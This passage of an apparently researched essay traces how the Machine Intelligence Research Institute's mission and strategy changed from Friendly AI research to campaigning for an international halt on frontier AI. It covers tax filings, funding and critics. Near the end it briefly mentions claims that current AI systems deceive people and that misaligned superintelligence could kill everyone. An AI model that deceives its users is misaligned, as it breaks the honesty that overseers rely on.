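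Yudkowsky was also less committed to Friendly AI than the video suggests. Habryka quoted a passage from one of Yudkowsky's papers in which he wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing human intelligence, and that he might "switch jobs" if a better way appeared.

### Mathematics and "formal tools"

In practice, MIRI pursued purpose (a) during these years. On 13 April 2013 it announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. Raising awareness had only just become an official purpose, so the bylaws listed what MIRI might do rather than its immediate plans.

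Muehlhauser gave his reasons at the October meeting. Nobody else seemed likely to make technical progress, and he thought some strategic questions would become clear only to people trying to design a safe system. Mathematical work attracted very able people and got a better response from universities. Other groups had also taken over much of MIRI's previous work on strategy, training and community-building.

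MIRI chose mathematics because it wanted to know in advance why an AI would behave well. A program that searches for solutions may find one that its designers never imagined and would not want. In an essay on its approach, MIRI argued that testing is essential but not enough, and that designers also need to understand why the search should produce only satisfactory solutions. A typical research topic was logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. A real AI would have to do this constantly, because it would never have time to work out everything that follows from the information it has. In its return for 2016, MIRI described Scott Garrabrant's work on this problem as its biggest result of the year.

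This research led to another mission statement. By July 2022, according to EA Forum, MIRI described its mission as producing "formal tools" for the "clean design and analysis" of AI systems with general abilities, so that these would be safer and more reliable. The words "clean design and analysis" also appear in a summary of MIRI's About page that a bibliography lists under 2021.

The starting date of the "formal tools" wording is less certain. In October 2016, MIRI (2016) wrote on the EA Forum that it wanted a "deeper and more formal understanding" of smarter-than-human systems, which is the same idea in different words. MIRI's research page *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* still gave the mission as ensuring a positive impact. That page includes a machine learning research agenda, which MIRI announced in May 2016 according to Open Philanthropy, one of its large funders. MIRI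 therefore probably adopted the "formal tools" wording between 2016 and 2021. The wording could be older, since MIRI often used more than one mission statement at a time.

As in 2000, this wording defined MIRI's mission by something it would make, but the product was now a set of tools that other people could use. It presented a means to MIRI's goal as the mission itself. It did not specify who would develop the AI systems, or mention that MIRI's bylaws allowed it to build a superintelligence.

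### The 2017 plan and clause (d)

In a fundraising post at the end of 2017, MIRI again treated building an AI as part of its strategy. It wanted someone to build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities needed to end the period in which an AI project could destroy humanity. People would use it for limited tasks, such as developing a technology that could prevent such a disaster, and would then have time to decide what they wanted for the long term. MIRI thought only a project with tight security and a commitment to the common good could do this safely.

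One commenter in the 2025 thread recalled that MIRI deliberately switched to this kind of design in about 2016, but was unsure of the date. Before then, MIRI had hoped to design an AI that would pursue humanity's deeper wishes on its own authority.

The plan fits the first half of clause (d) better than the second. MIRI now believed that someone had to build an aligned AI, so the condition "as necessary" depended on whether a sufficiently careful group other than MIRI would do it. But "humane, stable goals" describes an AI that can be trusted to act on its own values, whereas a minimal AI would carry out narrow tasks and rely on its human operators for humane judgement. The phrase could be read broadly enough to include a minimal AI, but the people who wrote it in 2013 probably had a more independent AI in mind.

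MIRI did not update the clause on its tax returns. Timelines gives the same purposes, (a) to (d), for 2013, 2014 and 2015. MIRI's return for 2016 begins with the same text, and all four purposes appear in its return for 2018, which is available through Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a database of charity filings. MIRI very probably used the same wording for 2017 and 2019, since it was still using it for 2024.

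The repeated misspellings suggest that someone copied the text from year to year. The returns for 2016 and 2018 both contain "purose", "reserach" and "smater-than-human". By 2024 someone had corrected these, but the passage about advising leaders around the world still had "leasers" for "leaders", a misprint that goes back to the return for 2013. The repeated wording is therefore weak evidence that the board reconsidered clause (d) each year and decided to keep it.

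The figures in MIRI's return for 2018 are a better guide to its work. MIRI spent about $2.56 million of its $2.63 million programme budget on research, including a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". The search was part of a programme that began in 2017 and that MIRI later judged to have largely failed. In the same return, MIRI reported no significant changes to its governing documents.

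## Halting the development of smarter-than-human AI, 2020 to 2025

At the end of 2020 MIRI was still looking for a way to build smarter-than-human AI safely. Three years later its main objective was an international agreement to stop anyone from building it. The change began when MIRI's own research failed.

### The failure of the 2017 research

In 2017 MIRI began a research programme to find new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which developers train neural networks. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published on 21 December 2020, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares was sure that it was going too slowly, though he did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too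 hard, or the theory was wrong. He thought alignment researchers had to finish before someone built AGI, so it was worth dropping a slow project for one with a real chance of finishing in time.

At this stage MIRI was only considering other research. It might host several approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry over some ideas from the 2017 work. It was also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals other groups had published. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

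The failure explains why MIRI gave up its plan, but not why it turned to governments. MIRI had long thought that an enforceable worldwide agreement was even less likely than a technical solution.

### What changed in 2023

MIRI gave its reasons in its "2024 Mission and Strategy Update", which Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, published on 4 January 2024. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. These staff now found it more plausible that building an AI able to destroy the world would take few or no new ideas, which would leave less time for alignment research. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI.

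The other surprise was the public's reaction. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reports that the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In December Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a US Senate forum on the subject, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking how likely they thought doomsday was.

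Yudkowsky had therefore called for a moratorium before MIRI had most of this evidence, and the response to his article became part of MIRI's case for adopting the aim. The evidence shows that people were paying attention, but not that they would support a halt. Many people read articles they disagree with, and signing the statement did not commit the companies' leaders to stopping anything. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

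### What MIRI wants halted, by whom and until when

MIRI has proposed two kinds of halt and a fallback.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would act | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agreement (MIRI, January 2024) | Progress toward smarter-than-human AI | The world's major governments | Until people understand such systems far better and can keep them from malicious or careless users |
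| Moratorium (Yudkowsky, March 2023) | New large training runs, worldwide | Governments, under an agreement that they enforce | Indefinitely |
| Off switch (the fallback) | Nothing at first | Governments and AI companies | Governments could order a halt later |

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The largest runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, so governments could enforce Yudkowsky's moratorium by tracking the chips. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A MIRI employee who had helped edit his article later called the wording a mistake, because the staff had not foreseen how readers would take it.

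The off switch is the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if policymakers later decide they must. Bourgon recommended it for the case where governments were not yet willing to impose a moratorium. It would require international controls on computing power and procedures for using them quickly. A country could support it without accepting MIRI's view of the danger, because it would not commit anyone to stopping development.

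In June 2024 MIRI (2024) publicised a proposal by its staff member Rob Bensinger that the United States should lead an international alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence. Bensinger was responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and argued that the US government should not race to build superintelligence.

MIRI is vaguest about when the halt should end. Bourgon set two conditions, better understanding and better security, but admitted in a footnote that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to resume. As an alternative, he mentioned Soares's proposal that researchers work on enhancing human intelligence or on running a copy of a human brain on a computer, where the risks would be far lower and success easier to recognise. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability and should leave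 it to enhanced humans. In their view, the halt might have to last for decades. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, said MIRI hoped for an agreement to stop "for a very long time".

### A constant mission and a printed dissent

Bourgon presented the halt as a new strategy for MIRI's long-standing mission. He wrote that "throughout its history" MIRI's goal had been to ensure that the long-term future goes well, and in particular that humanity safely transitions to a world with smarter-than-human AI. Two paragraphs later he wrote that the founders' goal had been to reach such AI as quickly as possible.

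He used the word "goal" for both. The founders believed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, so they plausibly wanted speed only as a way to a good future. But a mission to make the long-term future go well could cover almost any sincere plan, including opposite ones. Bourgon deliberately kept the mission broad and avoided building more into MIRI's identity, so that MIRI would be free to drop any belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong.

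The wish for superintelligence is a more specific link with the early institute. Elsewhere in the footnote, Bourgon wrote that MIRI would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. MIRI still expected great prosperity from an AI that turned out well, so Bourgon set conditions for ending the halt and did not ask for a permanent ban.

The update had three objectives: policy, communications and research. Communications served mainly to support policy, and Bourgon expected both to rank above research. Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme, disagreed, and MIRI printed her dissent in a footnote. She accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought MIRI's longer-term advantage was in research. She wanted technical work on safety standards, with arguments aimed at regulators, scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected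 that influencing the companies and building a consensus among researchers would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

Thiergart got part of what she wanted. By April 2024 she was one of the first two members of a new team for technical research on AI governance, whose planned work included alternative safety standards. MIRI also continued to spend more on research ($3.25 million) than on outreach ($1.76 million) in 2024. In 2025, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*, it spent $3.80 million on outreach and $1.76 million on research. MIRI published a book that year and spent about $350,000 on advertising, up from $250 in 2024.

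### Objections to the new aim

One reader of the January update on the EA Forum asked MIRI how confident it was that a "foundational research org" could move into policy and make a difference. MIRI did not answer directly in that discussion. Another reader predicted that MIRI would fail to gain much political influence but would put people off technical research. When someone else asked why it published its main views on LessWrong, MIRI replied that it was also building up its media work and considering more traditional places to publish. US law limits how much a charity may lobby, so MIRI worked with organisations that were freer to lobby.

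MIRI (2025) reported that by December 2025 members of Congress had told it that its book influenced their thinking, Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and one of its researchers had spoken to a scientific advisory board at the United Nations. These examples partly answer the doubt about whether MIRI could get a hearing, but they do not show that it can change policy. MIRI itself wrote that it remained to be seen how much action would follow.

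Other critics thought MIRI had given up on alignment too early. A commenter on LessWrong estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. Einstein dropped that assumption and made rapid progress, and the commenter saw no reason to rule out a similar breakthrough in alignment within ten years.

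This objection matters because MIRI's case depends on alignment taking too long. One of its staff wrote in the same discussion that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they did not hold this premise. Wei Dai, who had earlier criticised the plan to build Friendly AI, warned that MIRI could lose credibility if alignment research seemed to advance in the next few years, even if the progress was illusory. The staff member answered that MIRI's public case did not rest entirely on the problem being extremely hard, and that policymakers could more easily check that nobody had solved it and that experts disagreed about how to solve it.

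Replying to MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024, another LessWrong commenter put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20 per cent, and thought that several people at MIRI put it above 80 per cent. The commenter found MIRI's arguments too informal to justify shutting down a field, saying that they relied heavily on analogies and yielded few predictions that anyone could test before any disaster. The commenter also expected AI to be very good for people alive today, who would therefore lose a lot from a halt.

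Yudkowsky usually replies that it can be easier to predict how something will end than what will happen on the way. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, defended this view in the replies to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the EA Forum. He compared superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, which everyone can foresee will win even though nobody can foresee its moves. He added that AI systems now showed behaviour, such as deception, that MIRI had long predicted.

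The chess analogy supports only part of the argument. People trust Stockfish to win because it has a long record of winning and its goal is known. MIRI has to show separately that a superintelligence would have goals that lead it to kill everyone. As another participant told Sabien, an AI could be unsafe, or could even "win", without killing everyone. Evidence of deception in present systems makes the worry more credible but is far from establishing that outcome.

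### From "positive impact" to "hazards"

The communications strategy was blunter than the January update. Under the heading "Shut it Down", Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, wrote that MIRI's objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems (the most advanced ones) worldwide. She feared that ordinary political bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise, and thought governments would act strongly enough only if they understood that misaligned AI would kill everyone. In the meantime, she made a "less dramatic request" for the off switch. She repeated in a footnote that it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems.

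In December 2024 MIRI also changed its mission statement, to "addressing the most serious hazards" of smarter-than-human AI. The older mission of ensuring a positive impact presupposed that smarter-than-human AI would be created. MIRI could fulfil the new mission even if nobody built such an AI, which suits its aim of halting development. MIRI gave no reason for the rewording, and its Transparency page still had the older mission in November 2024.

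During 2025 MIRI came to treat the off switch as more than a fallback. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In the team's preferred scenario, countries first build an off switch and later use it for an internationally coordinated halt. The team then helped draft a treaty and developed it into a draft international agreement. MIRI describes the agreement's purpose as preventing the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which leaves room for building it later.

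MIRI published the draft treaty to coincide with the September 2025 release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The title had already appeared as a slogan in MIRI's June 2024 newsletter. The book's main claim is more limited than its title. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, which leaves open the possibility that people could build one safely after learning much more.

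In its appeal to donors that December, MIRI gave its goal as helping humanity make "smart and sober decisions" about smarter-than-human AI. This is the mildest of the recent wordings and does not commit MIRI to any particular decision, although further down the page MIRI wrote that the world needed to stop the race to superintelligence. The appeal was MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, and so a test of donors' support for the new strategy. It raised about $3.4 million including matching funds, or 56 per cent of its target. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* called this the strongest fundraising result in MIRI's history.

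### The About page, the tax return and the bylaws

On its current About page, MIRI describes its work as research and outreach to help prevent human extinction from superintelligence. It admits that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and calls for people to "stop AI development altogether" until someone solves the alignment problem. Taken literally, this call goes further than the earlier texts, because it would cover harmless programs as well as the most advanced systems. MIRI probably meant only frontier AI, which is the subject of its detailed proposals. The page also omits the January 2024 condition about keeping AI from malicious or careless users.

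The earliest known copy of the page's opening was made by the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, on 20 March 2026. The call to stop AI development is first recorded on 28 July 2026. Both passages may be older. The page's history of MIRI includes the publication of the book, so someone edited the page in or after September 2025, but that edit may have added only the entry about the book.

MIRI has not changed its official purpose to match its website. Its return for 2024, signed two months after the book came out, still gave the purposes from 2013, as its returns for 2020 to 2023 very probably did. The auditors' report, dated 15 July 2026, gives an even more outdated objective, which is to have a positive impact on society by studying the mathematics of intelligent behaviour.

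The bylaws probably still contain the 2013 purposes, though the returns are only weak evidence of this. MIRI would not have needed to amend the bylaws to campaign for a halt, because the 2013 purposes already allowed it to raise awareness and advise leaders in any country. MIRI can also argue that delaying smarter-than-human AI is now the best way to ensure that its creation has a positive impact.
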